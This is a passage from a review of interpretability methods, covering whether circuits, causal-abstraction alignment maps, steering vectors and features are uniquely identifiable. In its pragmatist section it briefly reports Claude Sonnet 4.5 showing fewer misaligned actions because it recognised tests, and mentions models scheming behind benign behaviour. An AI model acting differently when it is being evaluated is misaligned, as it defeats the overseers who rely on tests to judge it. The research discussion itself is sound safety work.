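For IOI, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. When Chen and colleagues set all other edges to zero, each circuit produced the right name on every test prompt. The rest of the model was right 46.2% of the time without A and 45.8% without B, so both circuits also passed the necessity test. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

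They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, mostly about grammar. All of these circuits were at least 91% accurate, and the overlap within each pair ranged from 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times with the penalty. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one, and they take this as evidence against a common core. But the circuits contained about 3% of the model's edges on average, and 20 random selections of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone also did the task with more than 90% accuracy, so they look very much like a small core.

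### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched these 11 edges for the smallest set that still worked and found a chain of three. The first edge leads from the input to the first feedforward block, the second from that block to the value input of one attention head in layer 10 (counting from 0), and the third from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain gave the right answer 86.7% of the time.

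The chain may be solving an easier problem than the full model. Because the head has no query or key input, it can't distinguish between words and attends to all of them equally. That could be enough for IOI, because the wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right one only once. If the head lowers the score of every word it attends to, it will lower the wrong name's score more. The circuit would then find the answer by counting names, without working out who gave what to whom.

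Chen and colleagues argue that even this small core isn't essential. When they removed one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. When they removed any two, it fell to about 31%, which means the model usually preferred the wrong name. The edges form a chain, which removing one link already breaks, so the second removal must lower accuracy through other routes in the model.

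They also tried to find circuits that avoid all three edges. They couldn't find one with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they succeeded after splitting the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. The split makes the task much easier, because if the right answer is always the first name in the prompt, a circuit can copy that name without checking which one is repeated. The result shows that each half of the task has circuits without the core, but not that the whole task does.

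### Why there might be many circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,491. If there are fewer distinguishable sums than that, some circuits must have nearly the same effect. Swapping one of these circuits for another leaves the model's top answer unchanged as long as their effects differ by less than half the gap between the scores of its top two answers.

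This counting argument doesn't guarantee two good circuits, because two sets of edges can have the same effect by giving the same wrong answers or by sharing most of their edges. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore assumes that two sets with matching effects and little overlap exist, and that their outputs stay close to the full model's. The theorem explains why such circuits would give the same answers, but the evidence that they exist comes from the experiments.

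A longer test also weakens the counting argument. If we record one score for each of 1,000 prompts and can distinguish 100 values of each score, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible results. That is more than the number of circuits with 1,000 edges, so we can no longer be sure that at least two of them give the same result.

### Does the full model use both circuits?

Researchers already knew that GPT-2 has *backup* heads, which do little until someone disables the heads they back up. Chen and colleagues argue that A and B differ from backup heads because both are active when the model runs normally.

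Their tests don't fully support this. If A and B were parallel routes, B should still work after A is removed. Without A, the model still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet it does no better than guessing. B may need the 96 edges it shares with A. Or it may work only when the model's other edges are inactive, as they were when B scored 100%. When only A is removed, roughly 30,000 of those other edges are active, and they may override B's answer.

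A circuit that works alone could therefore be one the full model hardly uses. The search makes this more likely because it tests huge numbers of subgraphs and keeps those that work with everything else set to zero, a condition that never occurred in training.

One could test this in the intact model by replacing only the messages on B's edges with those from a prompt where the other name is correct. If the model switches to the other prompt's answer, B influences the output in normal operation. Repeating the test with A, and with the edges that A and B share left unchanged, would show whether the model depends on one circuit, both, or mainly the shared edges.

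### Equivalent circuits or weak tests?

Some circuits appear equivalent only because the test is easy. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, several times with different random seeds. When the objective was only to choose the right name out of two, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their combined edges. When the objective was to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34%. Accuracy was similar, at 98.7% and 97.0% respectively. This suggests that many circuits can choose the right name but fewer can also reproduce the model's other predictions.

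The method of replacing edges matters too. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that have little effect. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which it visited attention heads. Of the edges that appeared in any run, 29% appeared in every run when ACDC replaced edges with messages from another prompt, compared with only 4% when it set them to zero.

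Even under a fixed test, different lists of edges can describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C", and the researchers varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges when their words were similar in frequency and 36.6% when they were not.

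Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the small extra difference arises because the model handles rare and common words in different ways. They took the edges that appeared in all the circuits and added those found only for one frequency group. Specialised edges should mainly help with words from that group, but the added edges improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

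Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits for rare and common words are interchangeable. This is convincing only if their method could have detected a difference, so they tested it on small transformers trained to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. They didn't check for specialisation at particular word positions or in features within a component.

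Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about a different set of circuits. He varied seven choices an analyst might reasonably make when searching for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, such as the search objective and how to replace edges. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and the two most common summaries of them contradicted each other on whether the behaviour was mainly in early or late layers.

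Mahale also checked whether the circuits were right about the same prompts. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. But circuits that are right half the time will agree on half the prompts by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the search isn't just picking different members of a class of interchangeable circuits.

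That is true of the whole collection, but many of these circuits barely do the task. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size, and a third of them had only 10 edges. If two circuits perform near chance, their errors should be unrelated. The result therefore shows that reasonable choices often lead to bad circuits, but not that good circuits behave differently from one another.

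At the size where circuits in the study were most accurate, two circuits agreed on about 92% of prompts, but kappa was still below 0.05, so their errors mostly fell on different prompts. Two circuits with the same average accuracy can therefore compute different things.

Requiring circuits to match the full model more closely would remove this problem. If two circuits each give the same answer as the full model on 99% of prompts, they must agree with each other on at least 98%. We then learn little more by comparing them on the same prompts. To find out whether they are equivalent, we need new kinds of prompts or interventions inside the model.

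### Planting a circuit

Some benchmarks use models with a planted circuit. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so we know which components carry out each step. But the compiled model is very different from a trained one, because most of its weights are zero and each feature has a separate direction.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, planted circuits by training instead. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They first assign each step of the program to particular components of a new transformer, and then train it with three objectives:

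1. The transformer gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. If we replace the value of one step with its value from another input, in both the program and the transformer, their outputs match.
3. If we make the same kind of replacement in a component outside the circuit, the transformer's output stays the same.

The third objective is needed because the first two allow unassigned components to contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until each passed all three tests on every validation example.

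To score a search method, they rank all edges by how strongly the method selects them and calculate the AUROC, the probability that a planted edge ranks above an unplanted one. They merge the query, key and value inputs of each head before scoring, because the training doesn't determine which of them the transformer uses. This sensibly avoids penalising a method for which of these inputs it selects. ACDC did significantly better than three of the four other methods, but its lead over the fourth, a gradient-based method, wasn't statistically significant.

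A method that finds a different working circuit could score worse than random guessing. Suppose a model has 100 edges, the planted circuit has 10, and a second circuit with 10 other edges does the task equally well. A method that selects the second circuit and ranks all other edges equally gets an AUROC of 0.44, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A method that returns both circuits together gets 0.94.

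Researchers still use this measure. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict planted edges and report a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 models not used in training. They rely on planted circuits because they know of no established way to obtain a unique correct circuit for a real-world transformer. They also prove that the effect of changing one edge can depend on another edge into the same component. Scoring edges separately can therefore miss edges that work only in combination.

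### Does InterpBench rule out alternatives?

InterpBench's training makes some alternative circuits unlikely. In the 16 main models, replacing any single component outside the circuit with its value from another input almost never changed the output. The largest effect was 9%, in one model, and most were zero. When components are replaced one at a time, the planted ones are nearly the only ones that affect the output.

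But a backup route could pass this test, since replacing one of two interchangeable components changes nothing. The main models were vulnerable to this because their training replaced only one outside component at a time. Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, trained by replacing a random half of the outside components at once, which should catch many backups. The published comparison of search methods used the earlier models.

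The planted circuit also doesn't always work alone. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. On one of the two tasks with numerical answers, accuracy was 0% when the answer had to be within 0.05 of the original, and 84% when it could differ by up to 0.25. They note that replacing so many components at once can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Even so, a method that looks for a circuit that works alone could reasonably return something other than the planted one.

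In another model, whose task is to return its input, replacing at least one planted component had no effect, so a method that correctly left that component out would lose points.

These problems don't show that InterpBench models contain other complete circuits. We could check by running Chen and colleagues' search on each model, with the planted circuit as the one to avoid. If the search repeatedly failed to find a good alternative, edge matching would be a fair score for that model. If it found one, we would have to decide whether the benchmark should accept the new circuit.

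### Does choosing the smallest circuit help?

Another benchmark, MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025), doesn't need a planted answer for ordinary models. According to Chen and colleagues, it gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with as few components as possible. Any circuit that does this can score well, so MIB avoids the main problem with edge matching.

However, preferring small circuits doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because two identical routes have the same size. When sizes differ, the smallest circuit may be smallest for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Circuit A has 131 fewer edges than B, but that isn't evidence that GPT-2 relies on A. Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation, and in their experiments, selecting for simplicity didn't leave a single answer.

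The choice also depends on how much accuracy we are willing to give up. If 85% is enough, the three-edge chain beats both A and B, although it may do the task by counting names. Choosing the smallest circuit is best understood as picking a canonical representative. This can make results easier to compare, but there may be nothing in the model that makes that circuit more correct than the others.

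### What a fairer score would check

A benchmark that accepts equivalent circuits has to decide which ones are equivalent, and the experiments above suggest five checks:

1. **Compare outputs prompt by prompt.** The circuit should match the full model's probabilities on each prompt, not just its average accuracy.
2. **Use prompts that expose shortcuts.** For IOI, these could include prompts in which both names appear equally often, so that counting names doesn't help.
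3. **Replace the other edges in more than one way.** A circuit that works only when everything else is zero may depend on that unusual condition.
4. **Remove the circuit.** If the rest of the model still does the task, the circuit has left out a route that also works.
5. **Intervene on the circuit in the intact model.** Changing its messages should change the output in the way the circuit predicts, which would be evidence that the model uses it.

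The designer should put the planted circuit through the same checks first. If it fails one, either the planting didn't work or the check is too strict, so other circuits should not be penalised for failing that check. A circuit that does as well as the planted one on every check should get full marks, however few edges they share. Edge matching would still be useful for the remaining circuits, because it can show which parts a method missed.

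The score also needs testing on models where we know the right answer. A designer could train one transformer with two interchangeable routes and another with two routes that produce the same outputs on common prompts but different outputs on rare ones. With a good score, the routes in the first model would count as equivalent and those in the second as distinct.

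## Can causal interventions single out the algorithm a network runs?

One check for circuits was to change a circuit's messages and see whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal abstraction* applies the same check to a whole algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm and where the network stores each of its variables, then changes those stored values and tests whether the network responds as the algorithm would. This is stricter than comparing answers, because two algorithms can give the same answer to every input and still respond differently when we change an intermediate value. But how much the test proves depends on how freely the researcher can choose where the variables are.

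### One interchange intervention

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second does (Q), then outputs whether P and Q are equal.

To test whether a network runs this algorithm, we need two inputs, a *base* and a *source*.

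| | Shapes | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | △ △ △ □ | true | false | false |
| Source | □ △ △ △ | false | true | false |
| Base with P from the source | △ △ △ □ | false | false | true |

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly store P.
2. Run it on the base, but replace those activations with the recorded ones before the later layers continue.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, which then predicts "true".
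4. Compare the two outputs.

This swap is an *interchange intervention*. The example is a good test because the network should answer "false" to both original inputs, so it can't pass by repeating either answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, and therefore 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable.

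### Where are the variables?

Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network in which four neurons store P and four others store Q. A trained network may instead spread both variables over the same neurons. In a smaller example from the same paper, two neurons store two bits as a vector rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs 1 if both bits are 1. It stores the bits (0, 1) as (0.34, 0.94), (1, 0) as (0.94, −0.34), and (1, 1) as (1.28, 0.60).

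Suppose the base is (0, 1) and we want to replace its first bit with the 1 from the source (1, 0). Copying the first neuron gives (0.94, 0.94), which isn't the code for (1, 1), and the network outputs 0. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the source's first coordinate and rotate back, we get (1.28, 0.60) and the network correctly outputs 1.

An *alignment map* specifies where the variables are, using a function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and a list of which coordinates store which variable. The function has to be reversible so that we can convert the coordinates back into activations after the swap. The standard method, *distributed alignment search*, uses a rotation (or a reflection) for φ. Training keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, as *Bucketing the Good Apples*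 (2026) describes. Researchers use this method on full-sized language models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a Llama model's reasoning about cyclic concepts.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the map between a given network and algorithm isn't unique. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If P occupies three coordinates, rotating them among themselves changes the map but not the result of any swap, so a benchmark should compare the subspace that stores P rather than individual directions. The ambiguity in the XOR network was more serious, because two different algorithms passed every test.

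### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, and it has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
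- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof constructs a map φ that works like a lookup table. Suppose we number the inputs, and the base is number 7 and the source is number 12. Because different inputs produce different activations, φ can set every coordinate to the input's number. The base becomes (7, 7, 7) and the source becomes (12, 12, 12). The first coordinate is supposed to store P and the second Q, while the third is spare. The first coordinate does determine P, since it identifies the input and we can work out P from the input.

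Swapping P now gives (12, 7, 7), a combination that no input produces without a swap, so we can choose which activations φ converts it back to. We pick activations that make the network output "true", as the algorithm requires, and do the same for every other such combination. There are uncountably many activations for each output but only countably many combinations, so each combination can have its own activations and the map stays reversible.

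The map supplies all the answers here, so we could "show" that the network runs a different algorithm just by filling the table with different answers.

A rotation doesn't have this freedom. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, a swap always produces

h_b + M(h_s − h_b),

where the matrix M projects onto the subspace assigned to the variable. The same M has to work for every pair of inputs, so we can't choose a separate destination for each one.

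### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. Their first test used hierarchical equality, with vectors of four numbers in place of shapes, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. For the algorithm that computes P and Q, non-linear maps gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. With rotations, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer, so rotations alone might have suggested that the network had finished using the two variables by then. Non-linear maps also reached more than 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

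Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, again on indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. They found maps with perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size, including the two smallest, which can't do the task even after full training.

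These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. A random network probably preserves enough information about the input for the map to learn the task itself. Geiger and colleagues note that when the base and the source are the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. Checking this case would expose the problem in an untrained network, which would fail, but not in a trained network that already gives the right answers.

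Non-linear maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them. When they used 1.28 million, it fitted no more than 55% of the swaps it was trained on. The map could apparently memorise the smaller set but not the larger one. A non-linear test can therefore still reject an algorithm, but the result may depend on the size of the map.

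### Held-out tests, controls and simpler maps

Testing a map on new kinds of input can reveal memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still had perfect IIA and rotations did fairly well. But new inputs of the same kind aren't enough to rule out memorisation. The equality experiments also tested on new random vectors, and the untrained networks still scored over 80%.

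A second safeguard is to fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of training, to a network with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of the model's training, even before it began, so the map's high score on the finished model is not evidence that the model runs the algorithm. Rotations had nearly perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Rotations need this safeguard too, because earlier studies cited by Sutter and colleagues sometimes found above-chance scores on models with random weights.

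Neither safeguard can show which of two algorithms a trained network runs, so Sutter and colleagues trained networks to run an algorithm chosen in advance. Their task has three yes-or-no comparisons, a, b and c, and the output is "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is the same as "b and (a or c)". One algorithm stores the values of "a and b" and "b and c", and the other stores b and "a or c". They trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's.

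With rotations, the planted algorithm had perfect IIA at that layer in both networks. The rival scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second, where a network that ignored every swap would score 0.5. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network, and both scored perfectly in the second. The test data were new here too, so these scores weren't simply the result of memorising the training examples.

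Researchers could also report IIA for a series of increasingly complex maps. If one algorithm needs only a rotation and another needs an eight-layer map, that is a reason to prefer the first. But there is no agreed way to decide whether 95% with a rotation is better than 100% with a one-layer map. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same problem arose with *probes*, classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and that researchers never settled the debate over it.

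The results also depend on how long the map trains. For the random 31-million-parameter model, the error barely changed between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 steps might have concluded that no map existed.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: giving each variable a separate part of the network, penalising maps that assume a real causal influence is absent, and swapping several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it.

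### Should maps be linear?

The planted networks are good evidence that restricting φ to rotations makes the test meaningful again. But each planted variable had its own set of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map. If the networks had stored the same variables in a non-linear code, the restricted test might have rejected the right algorithm. The restriction therefore assumes that networks store information linearly, and a low IIA can mean that either the algorithm or this assumption is wrong.

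The assumption has some support for large language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This is limited evidence, because researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

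Linear maps seem a reasonable default for language models, as long as researchers state the assumption along with the result. Sutter and colleagues are more sceptical and cite models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These examples don't rule out linear maps. A circle, for instance, lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that we can swap both of its coordinates together.

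### Many steering vectors, one effect

*Steering* is a simpler intervention, in which researchers add a vector v to a layer's activations, for instance to make a model more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering doesn't show that v is the model's own representation of politeness.

For small changes, the effect of v on the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each activation affects each output. If Ju = 0 for some other vector u, then

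J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv,

so v and v + u have the same effect. Suppose a layer has two activations and the output is their sum, so J = (1 1). Then u = (1, −1) has no effect, and the vectors (1, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 1) all raise the output by 1. The first and last are perpendicular, yet the output can't tell us which one we added. The effect, Jv, is identifiable, but v isn't. If we need a canonical representative, we could choose the shortest vector with that effect, (0.5, 0.5).

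A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token, so there may be no u that leaves them all unchanged. But steering experiments often measure only one score per prompt, such as how polite the reply is. For small changes, each prompt's expected score depends on v through a single number, so 100 prompts impose at most 100 linear conditions on v. In a layer with 4,096 activations, v can still change along at least 3,996 dimensions without affecting any of those scores. Successful steering therefore can't identify a unique direction, even if every direction affects some output.

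Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a vector v. They added random vectors perpendicular to v and used classifiers to compare the replies. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

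This evidence is weaker than it appears. The added vectors had length 1, while v was a raw difference between average activations. If v were ten times as long, adding one of them would change v's direction by less than six degrees.

In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added vectors as long as v and compared the model's output scores directly. Adding them changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as v itself had. A vector can be perpendicular to v without satisfying Ju = 0. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 1) is perpendicular to (1, 0), but adding it doubles the effect.

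Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the outputs less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the first change to the second was 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. But the replacement moves the activations about √2 times as far, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if all directions mattered equally. Only the Llama results are clearly lower than that.

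They also compared v with a vector along the direction in which activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by a Cohen's d of at most 0.25. This would be strong evidence of ambiguity if both vectors clearly changed the trait, but the published comparison gives only the difference in scores, and two vectors that barely affect a trait would also look equivalent. In another experiment, adding perpendicular vectors produced differences of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, well above the threshold.

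### Limits of the local argument

The matrix J differs between prompts, which makes exact equivalence harder to achieve. If J is (1 1) for one prompt and (1 2) for another, then adding (1, −1) has no effect on the first output but lowers the second by 1. Only the zero vector leaves both outputs unchanged. Testing more prompts can shrink the equivalence class, just as observing an agent in several environments can narrow down its reward function. Stronger steering may also separate vectors that have the same effect under weak steering, because the linear approximation becomes less accurate.

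To estimate how many directions have no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts. They found substantial variation in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions for Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 for Qwen. But a model could be sensitive to a direction in which its activations rarely vary, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation vector, 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 dimensions.

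### What an intervention benchmark can score

A benchmark can score how well an algorithm predicts a network's outputs under a stated set of interventions and family of maps. The designer might allow only rotations of the second layer, limit the number of coordinates per variable, and fix the amount of training. The score would be the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out swaps, reported next to the network's ordinary accuracy and the IIA for a random network. A high score would show that the algorithm predicts the network's outputs under these interventions and restrictions, but not that it is the only algorithm that does.

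Algorithms that make the same predictions under every permitted intervention should get the same score. Correct answers can also differ in how much detail they give. Suppose a network computes P and Q. A simpler algorithm that stores only P and compares the second pair in its final step also predicts every swap of P correctly. A benchmark shouldn't mark this algorithm wrong, but it can reward the fuller answer by including swaps of Q, which the simpler algorithm makes no predictions about.

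The designer can check whether the maps are too flexible by planting two rival algorithms in turn, as Sutter and colleagues did. If the rival scores as well as the planted algorithm, the benchmark should either count both as correct or allow only simpler maps. It would also help to plant some variables in a non-linear code, to measure how often allowing only linear maps rules out the right algorithm.

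For steering, the designer would have to specify the prompts, the steering strengths and the outputs to measure. A submitted vector that has the same effects as the planted one under those conditions should get full marks, even if the two are perpendicular.

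## Are there "true features" for a benchmark to recover?

A benchmark's designer plants the correct structure. Nobody does this in an ordinary trained network, and researchers disagree about whether such a network has one correct set of features. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many work on the assumption that networks encode internal variables, or features, in their activations. Some reviews go further and describe the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" or "carving neural networks at their joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) quotes these descriptions and objects that they take a single natural decomposition for granted.

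Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Does a network have privileged internal units, so that one way of dividing it up is correct?
- Can the available evidence identify those units?
- Does anyone who uses the explanation need them?

A network could have a correct decomposition that no experiment reveals, and an engineer could control the network's behaviour without knowing that decomposition.

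We can partly tell from a network's mathematics whether it has privileged units. As with an autoencoder's codes, we can rotate the output of one layer if the next layer undoes the rotation, so this step favours no particular axes. But many layers also apply a function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The result depends on the axes, so such layers do single out their neurons. However, features often don't match single neurons, so the dispute is mostly about directions and subspaces that the architecture doesn't single out.

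### Explanations that no evidence can separate

Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* when incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives an example from Newton's physics. Newton assumed that the solar system's centre of gravity is at rest in absolute space. A theory that keeps his laws but has everything drifting together at a constant 10 kilometres per second contradicts that assumption, yet it predicts the same result for every measurement.

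Van Fraassen responded with *constructive empiricism*, the view that science aims for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning correct about everything observable. We can accept such a theory without believing its claims about things we can't observe. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to SAEs. A researcher can use an SAE's features to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

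The comparison is imperfect because van Fraassen's doubts concerned things we can't observe, such as electrons, whereas we can read every activation in a network. We are still uncertain how to divide the activations into parts.

### The realist case

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could see. Their main argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, which holds that our theories' success in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They argue that trained networks also accurately predict data they have never seen, so their internal variables probably correspond to real structure in the world.

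They then apply the argument to the researcher's own explanation. Suppose it accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass three tests for representing a property:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The model uses that information, so removing it harms performance.
3. Changing the activations can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't.

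It would then be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation had nothing to do with how the network works.

This is a good argument that there is something to find, but it doesn't support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that a network's ideal explanation is unique. A remixed set of features can reproduce the same activations, so the argument supports that set equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a particular researcher depends on the concepts the researcher starts with and the precision the task requires. For instance, anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear.

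Realists can still blame much of the present disagreement on immature methods. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding networks, without claiming that their features are unique. He argues that outward behaviour may not reveal whether a model is scheming, and that methods we understand are more likely to keep working on future models. He also sees progress. A 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. This shows that networks can have simple parts, but the models his team studied were trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, and ordinary networks may not have them.

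### The pragmatist case

Pragmatists ask only that a decomposition help us predict and control behaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers could use the vector without knowing whether it was the model's own representation of being tested.

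Williams and colleagues reach a similar position from the philosophy of biology. We can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. Likewise, a larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones. We can ask which version is more useful for, say, controlling outputs or detecting deception, rather than which is correct.

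Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on SAE features, which have failed when the data changed. Google DeepMind shares part of this worry and warns that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only explicit admissions.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't require unique features. Suppose ten explanations fit everything we have observed, and all ten predict that a steering vector will also work in French. Then the data determine the prediction but not the explanation. If six predict success and four predict failure, we need an experiment that separates those two groups, but we still don't need to find the one true explanation.

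### What equally good explanations share

According to a third view, whatever all the equally good explanations have in common is real. In Newton's case, they give the same relative speeds for bodies but different absolute speeds. Philosophers call a version of this view *structural realism*. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to Bertrand Russell and John Worrall, who argued that scientists tend to keep a theory's mathematical structure when they abandon its entities. For SAEs, the shared structure might be a subspace that every run finds, even if the directions within it differ from run to run.

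Research on modular addition shows how a search for common structure can work. Small networks learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described two circuits for the next step. The "clock" circuit adds the two angles, which gives another point on the circle, while the "pizza" circuit adds the two points as vectors, which can give a point anywhere in a disc.

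These accounts make different predictions. If the numbers are in their usual order around a circle of radius 1, a clock sends 15 + 15 and 10 + 20 to the same point, while a pizza sends them in the same direction but to distances of 2 and about 1.72 from the centre.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined a group of first-layer neurons in one supposed clock network and one supposed pizza network, using Zhong and colleagues' trained models. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise found that the two types carry out the same abstract algorithm, despite low-level differences. The clock and pizza accounts did conflict, and measurement helped to settle the conflict.

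The weakness of this third view is that the common structure depends on which explanations we compare. If we allow unrestricted alignment maps, very little common structure may remain. Redundancy causes a different problem, because two interchangeable routes through a network may share no parts. An explanation that kept only their shared parts would then be empty, even though both routes exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes *underspecification*, where several descriptions fit the same evidence, from *overdetermination*, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. Looking for common structure makes sense under underspecification, but under overdetermination a complete explanation has to include every mechanism.

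### Features relative to assumptions

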